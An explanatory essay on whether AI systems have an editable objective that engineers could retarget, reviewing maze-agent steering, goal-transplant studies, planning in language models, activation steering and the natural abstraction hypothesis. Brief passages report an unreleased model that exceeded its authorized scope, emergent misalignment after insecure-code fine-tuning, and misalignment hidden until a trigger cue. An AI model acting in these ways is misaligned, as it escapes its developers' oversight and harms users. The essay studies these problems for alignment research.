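| Planner | Original objective | Behavior with the new objective "reach a door" |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | Reach red things | Goes to a door |
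| Chooses the worst plan | Avoid red things | Avoids doors |
| Ignores its objective | None | Still goes to red things |
| Looks only one step ahead | Take exactly the steps it takes now | Goes to a door only if one is a single step away |

Nobody could distinguish these by watching the unedited agent, but they predict different behavior once someone changes its objective. The definition of a slot therefore has to refer to interventions.

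An observer might instead choose the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two descriptions in the table consist of the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum. The second row reverses both the planner and the reward in the first, which adds only two minus signs.

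They argue that a reasonable account of a person would be much longer because it would have to include the person's biases in detail. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing a high but irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that preferences and biases together contain more information than behavior does, so nobody can deduce them from behavior alone.

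The claim that reasonable accounts are longer is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A critic replied that a description can contain more information than the behavior and still be the shortest way to produce it. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe together contain more information than a list of everything that has happened, yet they may be the shortest way to generate that list.

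This objection seems right for the maze agent, since "take the shortest route to something red" is probably the shortest description of its behavior across all mazes. It is less convincing for people, whose brains may not divide neatly into a planner and an objective. Even for the maze agent, the shortest-route description is only slightly simpler than its reversed version.

A mistake could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, for any policy an AI follows on someone's behalf, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives that policy a loss at least half the worst possible.

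### What access to the internals adds

Engineers who can edit an agent can test the descriptions in the table, but they still have to decide which part to call the objective. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would say no without a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned its beliefs, preferences and biases.

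The maze agent's world model *M* predicts where a route ends, and *U* checks whether that place contains something red. The same computation could also be described as having no world model, only an objective *U*′(*s*, *p*) = *U*(*M*(*s*, *p*)) that scores routes directly. But to replace *U*′, engineers would have to write a function that works out where every route ends and then checks for a door.

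The definition of a slot favors *U* over *U*′ because it requires the agent's predictions to stay the same. It therefore assumes that predictions and skill are not part of what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as a preference or as rational behavior "normative". They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong.

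The assumption is easy to accept about the maze agent but harder to accept about a person. Someone who pays extra for a familiar brand may enjoy the familiarity or wrongly expect the product to be better. If surgeons could remove the brand's effect by editing part of the brain, they would know where it came from, but not whether they had corrected a mistake or removed something the person cared about.

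Engineers who retarget an AI can skip this question for its old objective, which they are discarding. If the new objective is human values, though, they have to answer it about people, because the concept they choose must separate what people want from the mistakes people make.

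## Attempts to change a trained system's goal from the inside

Only an intervention can show whether a system has an objective slot, so the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edited trained networks. An edit that sends an agent somewhere new may have changed its goal, its belief about where the goal is, or a reflex, which is a habit that a situation triggers without planning. Most edits that researchers have called retargeting seem to have changed a belief or a reflex.

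### The maze network and its cheese

The best-known attempt is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examined a network of 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and either moves one square in any of four directions or stays still. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

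The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps between them. An agent that compared whole routes would choose based on the number of steps. This network seems to pursue cheese more strongly when the cheese is visibly close, much as shard theory would predict.

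About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers found, by eye, 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced their values with values from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely action at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese.

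The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5, at a place they chose. The network often walked to that place instead of to the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the cheese out of the maze and targeted each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the steps on the direct path. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. An agent choosing randomly among its five actions would score 0.2. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means only a 1.3% chance of taking every step correctly (0.647 to the power 10), though an agent that wanders may still arrive.

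Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target. Real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than either edit did, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations and the edit as retargeting, but in the planning formula the edit seems to have changed *s*, the current state, rather than *U*. The network acted as if there were cheese at the marked place. It also sometimes ignored that place, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so its odd mixture of goals remained. New evidence could not correct the false belief because the researchers reinserted the false value at every step.

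In a second kind of edit, they subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. But the effect was often the same as if the network had not seen the cheese, which again suggests that the edit changed a belief rather than a goal. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector, they got both effects at once. This is the closest the study came to changing a goal, and it changed the balance between two goals that the network had already learned in training.

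### Two searches for a movable goal

Two later projects set out to test Wentworth's proposal in small agents. In 2024 a researcher trained a network on a 4 by 4 grid containing a moving obstacle and three keys, including a blue one and a purple one. The reward alternated between favoring the purple key and favoring the blue key, starting with purple, for short stretches of training of equal length. The grid did not show which key was currently worth more, so that information had to be in the agent's weights.

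At first the agent needed more than one stretch of training to get good at either task. Later it could switch within a single stretch and earn 0.9 to 0.95 out of 1, with all ten random seeds. The researcher took this as a sign that the network keeps its skills and its goal in separate places, and planned to find the goal and edit it so that the agent would fetch a yellow key. The progress report ends before that edit. The fast switching shows that most of what the agent learned serves both goals, but not that a single part of the network holds the color, because training could be making small changes in many places each time.

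The second project, *Searching for Goals* (June 2025), used a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The game looks well suited to producing a reusable planner. Most of its many achievements depend on earlier ones (a pickaxe needs a crafting table, which needs wood), and skill at fighting, surviving and navigating helps with all of them.

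The study first looked for the goal in the activations by training linear probes to predict, for example, the agent's next achievement and the next item it would collect. The probes did well, but so did probes given only the raw game state, since it is often obvious what a player should do next. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue a different goal.

The study then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a single new reward such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, with a penalty for large changes to the weights. It transplanted the most changed weights from each copy into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent score as well on the new reward as the specially trained copy.

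The transplants had some of the properties one would want from a slot. An agent given two sets of weights usually pursued both goals. Repeated training on the same reward changed many of the same weights. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped heavily, as one would expect if the two tasks share skills.

But each goal had its own set of weights. There was no common place where someone could write a goal of their choice, and the only way to get the weights for a new goal was to train an agent on it. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes and no retargetable long-range reasoning. On this reading, the transplanted weights for gathering coal strengthen habits that lead to coal, and the agent never plans how to get it.

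The study examined one agent with a few methods, so it could have missed a planner. Still, the result weakens the argument that varied tasks produce general planners, because Craftax was chosen for its variety. The study expresses hope that language models will be different, because their training text covers nearly every goal engineers might want to give them.

### New training on top of old goals

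If there is no goal slot to edit, the obvious alternative is to train the agent on the new goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what this does to an agent's existing goals. They trained agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a different object. They put each of the resulting 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

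The agents chose between two objects fairly consistently, even though their training had not covered how to make that choice. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. These predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs the researchers had not used to calculate the scores.

The scores showed that shape mattered more than color, and that values from the first round of training survived the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

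Brown and Young explain this with a small model. Suppose that an object's value is the sum of a value for its color and a value for its shape, and that training raises both by equal amounts until the total reaches a fixed level, *T*. If *w* is the list of feature values and *φ* marks the two features of the training goal with ones, then training changes *w* to

*w* + ((*T* − *φ* · *w*) / 2) *φ*

Let *T* be 2 and let all the values start at 0. Training on red crosses gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 1. The agent then trains on black crosses. Their shape already makes these worth 1, so training adds 0.5 to black and 0.5 to cross and stops. A black cross is now worth 2, but a red cross is worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. When the agent takes one of the two, it takes the red one about 62% of the time, even though it has just trained on black ones.

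In the full model, unlike this version, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. With a single set of 57 fitted numbers, the full model predicted the preferences of a larger group of 298 agents that included some trained with distracting objects. After the researchers fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order mattered less than the example suggests. All the agents had the same design and trained only in mazes.

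Adding a goal by training therefore doesn't reliably remove the old one, and the old goal may be apparent only in situations where both goals are available. The list *w* resembles the goal weights of the successor-feature agents, but it describes the agents' behavior from outside, and nobody has found those numbers inside the networks.

### Plans inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Features (components of the activations that each respond to one concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended with "rabbit". In 25 other poems,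 the researchers injected a word of their own at the line break. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with that word and changed the rest of the line to suit it.

Injecting a word into the model looks more like changing its goal than anything in the mazes did, because the model wrote a sensible line that led up to the word. However, the word was only a subgoal. When the researchers injected "green" into a poem whose first line ended in "light", the model ended its line with "green", and the couplet no longer rhymed. A planner whose outermost goal was a rhyming couplet should have rejected "green". The edit may have been strong enough to override such a check, or the model may not have one.

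*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, which the paper calls forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that make that word fit, which it calls backward planning. Reading the future word from the activations with a probe is not enough, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

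Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". To choose correctly, a model has to represent "accountant" internally before it writes the article. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an". Multiplying those features by five in cases that a model had got wrong made it much more likely to write "an".

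Couplets were harder. The researchers suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, they rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time. But the models were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the line they had written under steering than from their original line. They hadn't written the earlier part of the line to lead to the new rhyme, so they showed forward planning but little backward planning.

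In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found large differences between models. They copied the activations at the line break in one poem into another poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected the rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer, though they tried only five pairs of poems and the uncertainty range is 48% to 78%. Five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens, accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap did almost nothing, although a probe could read the coming rhyme at the same spot. Those models instead use the rhyming word in the first line when they generate the rhyme.

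*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports signs of planning even in the smallest models it examined. In all three studies, the signs grow stronger with model size. It may matter more for the proposal that Hanna and Ameisen saw separate abilities for separate tasks and no unified planning mechanism. They think a model learns to plan for "an" because that often helps it predict text, but may not learn to plan couplets, which are rarer.

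They also point out that ordinary pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the right preparation for a word even when the model fails to. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may have more reason to look ahead. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger than Qwen-3 14B and have had much more reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that those models lack a general planner.

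### How far a prompt works as a slot

Engineers who cannot find where a trained system represents its goal can instead build a goal-conditioned policy, a rule for choosing actions that takes the goal as an input. But setting that input correctly doesn't determine what the agent will pursue. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that was given the right goal but went to the nearest region that its own representation rated as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

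In a language-model agent, the slot is the prompt. A program repeatedly shows the model a description of its task and situation, then carries out the action the model writes. A prompt fits the definition of a slot very well because it can hold any goal that someone can put into words, and changing the task doesn't change the model's knowledge or most of its skill. It also does part of what Wentworth wanted interpretability tools to do. If the prompt says "do what the user intends", the model interprets these words with its own concept of user intention, so nobody has to find that concept among its activations.

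Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how closely a model keeps to a goal given in its prompt. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. It made the optimal move 97% of the time in small grids and 79% of the time in 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could work out subgoals from the goal in the prompt.

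The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association.

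Some of the model's other mistakes came from errors in its internal map of the grid. The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct this map from the model's activations. The probe recovered about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal roughly where they were. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Someone who saw only the model's behavior might mistake these moves for evidence of a different goal. But the reconstruction is rough, and the real map was a slightly better predictor of the model's moves overall.

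In early experiments on 7 by 7 grids, researchers took the model's activations for a grid in which the goal square or the agent was somewhere else and put them into the original run. Doing this at a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, while doing it at all layers at once always did. Replacing every layer's activations for the map is close to replacing the map itself, so this edit changed the model's belief about where things were, and the instruction to reach the goal square stayed the same. The experiments tested only three layers individually, so they don't rule out a small edit that works.

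One way to describe a prompt is that it supplies *U*, the outermost objective. Another is that it supplies information about what somebody wants, like an employer's instructions to an employee, while the outermost objective, something like "do what the prompt asks, within certain limits", is in the weights. The two descriptions predict the same behavior for most tasks, but not when a prompt asks for something that training discouraged. If the prompt set the objective, the model would comply. Models often refuse, so the second description seems closer to the truth.

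The prompt does not contain the character that developers train into a model, such as honesty or caution, or the habits the model picks up in reinforcement learning. That training strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not anyone would have asked for it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. To change a model's character or habits, a developer has to edit the model or train it.

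### Steering and trained character

The most common way to edit a language model while it runs is activation steering. In its simplest form, it adds a concept's direction *v* to the activations *h* at each token, with a strength *s*:

*h* ← *h* + *s v*

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sorts the variants by how much they depend on what the model is doing. A controller can raise or lower *s* as the text goes on. A gate can switch the edit on only when the prompt resembles a chosen condition. Some other methods learn an edit that scales with the current activations, and others push activations back towards the model's normal range.

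These methods were not designed to replace a planner's objective. The simplest, a constant push, is badly suited to doing so because it would also disturb the planner's subgoals. A gate could in principle change only the outermost goal, but researchers would first have to find where the model sets it.

In early 2025, the AxBench benchmark by Wu and colleagues compared prompting with steering on two Gemma 2 models, and prompting controlled the output better than every steering method tested. Some steering variants came out later, so the ranking may have changed. Similarly, in the maze network, moving the real cheese worked better than editing the channels that track it. Changing an input that a system already responds to affects everything that depends on that input, while an internal edit affects only the parts that researchers have found.

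Steering is more useful for changing things that a prompt doesn't affect. Chen and colleagues (2025) described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. They find each vector by comparing the model's activations when its instructions encourage the trait and when they discourage it. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait. When further training changes a model's character, its activations tend to shift along the corresponding vector, so developers can use the vectors to detect such changes.

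A trait such as flattery isn't a goal in the sense the proposal needs. It affects how a model does almost any task, but it doesn't score outcomes, so a planner couldn't use it as *U*. Editing a trait is closer to changing a very general reflex.

Research on emergent misalignment showed how general these dispositions can be. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a narrow task, writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Brown and Young mention this among the worrying results that motivated their maze experiments.

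This result is somewhat encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that many behaviors depend on something shared. If a narrow change can make a model behave worse broadly, there may be a part of the model that engineers could adjust to make it behave better. That part would be the closest thing to a slot for the model's character, even if it held a disposition rather than an objective.

Engineers would find it hard to tell whether they had changed the system's goal. Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies for misalignment can leave it in place but hidden, so that the model behaves well until a prompt contains a particular cue. Engineers who tested the two-shard delivery robot only on the street would have the same problem.

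## Natural concepts and whether networks learn them

Engineers who found an objective slot would still need a concept to put in it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis for that concept. The hypothesis combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### The claims inside the hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides it into three:

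1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only how far the gear has turned. Wentworth thinks that noise and chaos wipe out most other details before they can affect anything distant. When balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can say where a particular ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer can still use them to make predictions.

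If the world works like this, learners with different aims will need many of the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, and so does a dog chasing the cat, but neither gains anything by tracking individual hairs. AI systems could also converge on good summaries that no human has used, and engineers would not recognize their target among them.

Three researchers who reviewed the theory in March 2023 identified a further claim, that natural concepts are roughly discrete. If learners could track any mixture of properties, such as a gear's speed squared times its temperature rather than each separately, engineers who located a concept approximately might have found a slightly different one. If concepts are discrete, engineers only need to point close enough to the one they want.

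Wentworth's evidence that concepts are discrete is that people work out what a word means from a few examples, which they couldn't do if there were as many possible meanings as arrangements of atoms. He accepts that people lack concepts they have never needed, so islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he denies that two people's concepts of snow could be arbitrarily close and yet different.

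One commenter replied that people in the same environment form different concepts if their tools differ. Traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands picture a third and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists took this third island for an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. This counts against the idea that everyone who sails the same sea will use the same concepts, but they may still be able to learn each other's. That may be enough for the proposal if the AI learns ours.

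### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the idea mathematically precise. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world that an agent can observe. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, or nearly does, so *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε.

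*H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing one part. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If ε is 0, each part determines Λ exactly.

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand, and someone tosses it in two batches of 100. The share of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, so the halfway point, 0.5, is 7.5 standard deviations from either bias. A coin with a bias of 0.2 gives 50 or more heads about twice in 100 billion batches, so either batch alone is enough to identify the bias almost perfectly.

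The bias also meets the mediation condition. When the bias is unknown, the shares of heads in the two batches have a correlation of 0.98. Once someone knows that the bias is 0.2, the first batch gives no further help in predicting the second.

The exact number of heads in the first batch is not a natural latent. Conditioning on it makes the batches independent, because it contains everything the first batch reveals about the bias. But the second batch doesn't determine it, since a coin that gave 18 heads in the first batch might give 23 in the second.

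How natural the bias is depends on how much information each part of the world carries about it. If the two possible biases were 0.49 and 0.51, a batch of 100 tosses would point to the right one only about 58% of the time. Each batch would need about 140,000 tosses to identify the bias as clearly as in the first example.

Wentworth and Lorell's physical example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are almost independent. Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts of the system share a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either part, and are independent given that quantity.

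### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to say when one agent's concept must be expressible in another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment, and they make three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂.
2. They make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂.
3. Each agent's latent variables make *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, so they fully explain how the two parts are related.

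Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half has a short proof in the exact case. Let Λ be Alice's natural latent. Each part determines it, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But both equal Λ, so Λ is independent of itself and can have only one value. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

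For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses *X*₁ as his latent, which the assumptions allow. Alice's latent can be a function of his only if *X*₁ alone determines it. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine it too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition. In the coin example, Bob's latent might be just the number of heads in the first batch. Alice can still recover her concept from it by checking whether that number is below 50.

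The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In another of their examples, a coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and Alice's concept is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who sees a second batch still has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept.

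For the proposal, people would be Alice and the AI would be Bob. If "door" is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and the AI meets the assumptions, then its latents contain the information needed to identify doors, even if its other concepts are very strange. Engineers would know this without examining the AI.

The assumptions limit how useful this guarantee is. An AI that surpasses people will presumably predict some things better than they do, and the theorem doesn't cover those things. It also doesn't show that training produces latents that explain everything linking the two parts. The orbit network that failed to learn Newton's law was an excellent predictor, but nobody has shown that its activations contain such latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that training would produce them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts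 are related, so a system with limited room to pass information along should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from either part alone, so a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs should tend to track it.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

The 2023 reviewers thought that natural abstractions were worth studying but that the theory left out important pieces, and Wentworth answered them point by point. For retargeting, their most serious objection was that the theory deals with information and ignores how a system encodes it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function scrambles a message without losing anything, the scrambled version contains the same information as the original, but nobody can use that information.

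Wentworth said he "totally" agreed and that encoding was the main thing he had been working on. The 2025 theorem still doesn't address encoding. Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's even if computing that function would take longer than the age of the universe. Engineers need a function that is practical to compute, because the planner has to evaluate the concept for every plan it considers.

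The reviewers also objected that what counts as natural depends on how one divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But physicists often describe two particles by their center of mass and the distance between them. In that description, only the center of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

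Wentworth replied that physics strongly favors dividing the world into local patches of space and time. One reviewer remained doubtful because centers of mass are also a reasonable description, and because many small local changes of description can add up to a large one. The 2025 theorem handles the problem by assuming that the agents agree on a division. This assumption seems plausible for people and a robot with cameras, but harder to justify for a language model, whose observations are pieces of text.

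The early theorems described what happens at infinite distance, where even a gear's rotation no longer matters. Wentworth agreed that this was a flaw, and the 2025 theorem works for two finite parts with a measurable error. He also conceded that he had been "overexcited" when he said it was basically proven that distant information has a small summary.

The reviewers worried most about the lack of experiments, since Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim. Almost two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major test. Wentworth answered that he had run simple checks on small image networks and was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to persuade outsiders. A commenter pointed out that a claim about what "most" learning systems do is hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Most of the evidence about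 the hypothesis now comes from researchers who were studying neural networks for other reasons.

### Do separately trained models converge?

Some image models became more alike as they improved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a 2021 paper named this the "Anna Karenina scenario" because successful models might all be alike, as happy families are in the novel's opening line. In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT extended the idea with the platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some models learned from images and others from text.

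Researchers test this by checking whether two models place the same things close together. Suppose they have 1,000 captioned photographs. For each one, they list the ten nearest photographs in an image model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbors by chance. An overlap of 16% would be sixteen times the chance level, but most of the neighbors would still differ.

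A research group at EPFL, a Swiss university, reopened the question because its members doubted that anyone knew what the similarity scores meant. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports that the group found "a more complex picture" than simple convergence. A rising score shows that models are becoming more alike in some respect, but the score is an average over thousands of inputs and could hide a mismatch in the particular concept a planner needs.

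Controlled experiments avoid some of this ambiguity, because researchers know what the models should have learned. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models trained on entirely different tasks involving the same cities developed internal representations with similar geometry, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts.

Chemistry provides similar evidence. Researchers compared models that receive molecules as strings of text, as graphs or as three-dimensional arrangements of atoms, and found that the models represent small molecules in highly similar ways. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they improved.

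*An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* argues that findings like these show less than they seem to, because models converge on a human-scale picture of the world, as recorded by human instruments and theories, rather than on divisions that exist in nature. This is a good objection to the claim that any mind would form these concepts, since all the models learned from data that people collected.

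It weakens the proposal much less, since engineers want the AI to have human concepts and don't need aliens to share them. But it suggests that an AI's concepts could match human ones less closely if the AI learned less from human data and more from its own trial and error.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more modest explanation of the evidence, based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water. Squid need this too, but they have no backbone and evolved a very different shape. Similarly, learners might converge on a concept only if they share certain features of design and training. Natural latents would then be one source of convergence among several.

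A commenter replied that the natural abstraction hypothesis relies only on the pressures to predict well and to use little time and memory, which nearly all learners share. The commenter argued that if convergence required other shared pressures too, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting.

Further pressures do seem to matter for image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but a barely visible change can make it classify an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give the same answer for copies of each image at several resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For instance, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white areas as snow.

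Both kinds of classifier learned something that matches the human concept on ordinary photographs, but only what the second kind learned still roughly matched it when an optimizer searched for exceptions. A planner would search for exceptions in the same way, so the first kind's concept of an apple would make a poor objective. Agreement between models, or between a model and people, therefore supports the proposal only if it holds under optimization, but the convergence studies mostly measure agreement on ordinary inputs.

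### Fractured concepts

Two networks can also behave identically while organizing their knowledge in very different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and its distance from the center, and returns the point's color. The finished picture therefore shows everything the network can do, and researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture.

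The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images, with no fixed objective, by choosing their favorites from 15 variations at a time. The researchers then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look the same.

Symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Most neurons in the trained network show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the face become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth wider or make one eye wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways and usually broke its symmetry.

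Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do work that one shared part could do, such as drawing the left and right halves of the face. It is entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent. To check whether the neurons only looked disorganized because they were viewed separately, they also analyzed combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions, and they still found the disorder.

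They suspect that the order of learning matters. Among the bred skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, so later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image and did not have to produce symmetry first. An earlier experiment supports this explanation. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce existing Picbreeder images, the networks it produced were much larger than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target was the problem.

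These are tiny networks that each learned one image, and the evidence about large models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, either because it had one procedure for everything or because it had learned enough separate procedures to cover both cases. We can't tell which from its answers, just as we can't tell from the skull image how the network produced it.

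Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on far more data might unify fractured representations. The experiment with cities gives some reason to expect this, because training on several tasks made separate models more alike. But models that become more alike could each still be fractured. Two models could place the same objects near each other while each uses separate machinery for objects in different contexts.

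### Whether the planner could use the concept

Fracture could lead engineers to retarget the search to only part of a concept. Suppose that an AI uses one set of components to recognize consent in contracts and another to recognize it in conversation, with no shared concept behind them. Engineers who study the AI while it reads contracts might find only the first set and connect it to the planner. The planner would then pass every test with contracts but might ignore a spoken refusal.

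Decoding the concept from activations would not reveal this problem, as the Othello networks showed. A better test would change the concept in one place and check whether everything that should depend on it changes too. The bred skull would pass this test for symmetry, because one weight can alter both halves of the face, but the trained skull would fail it.

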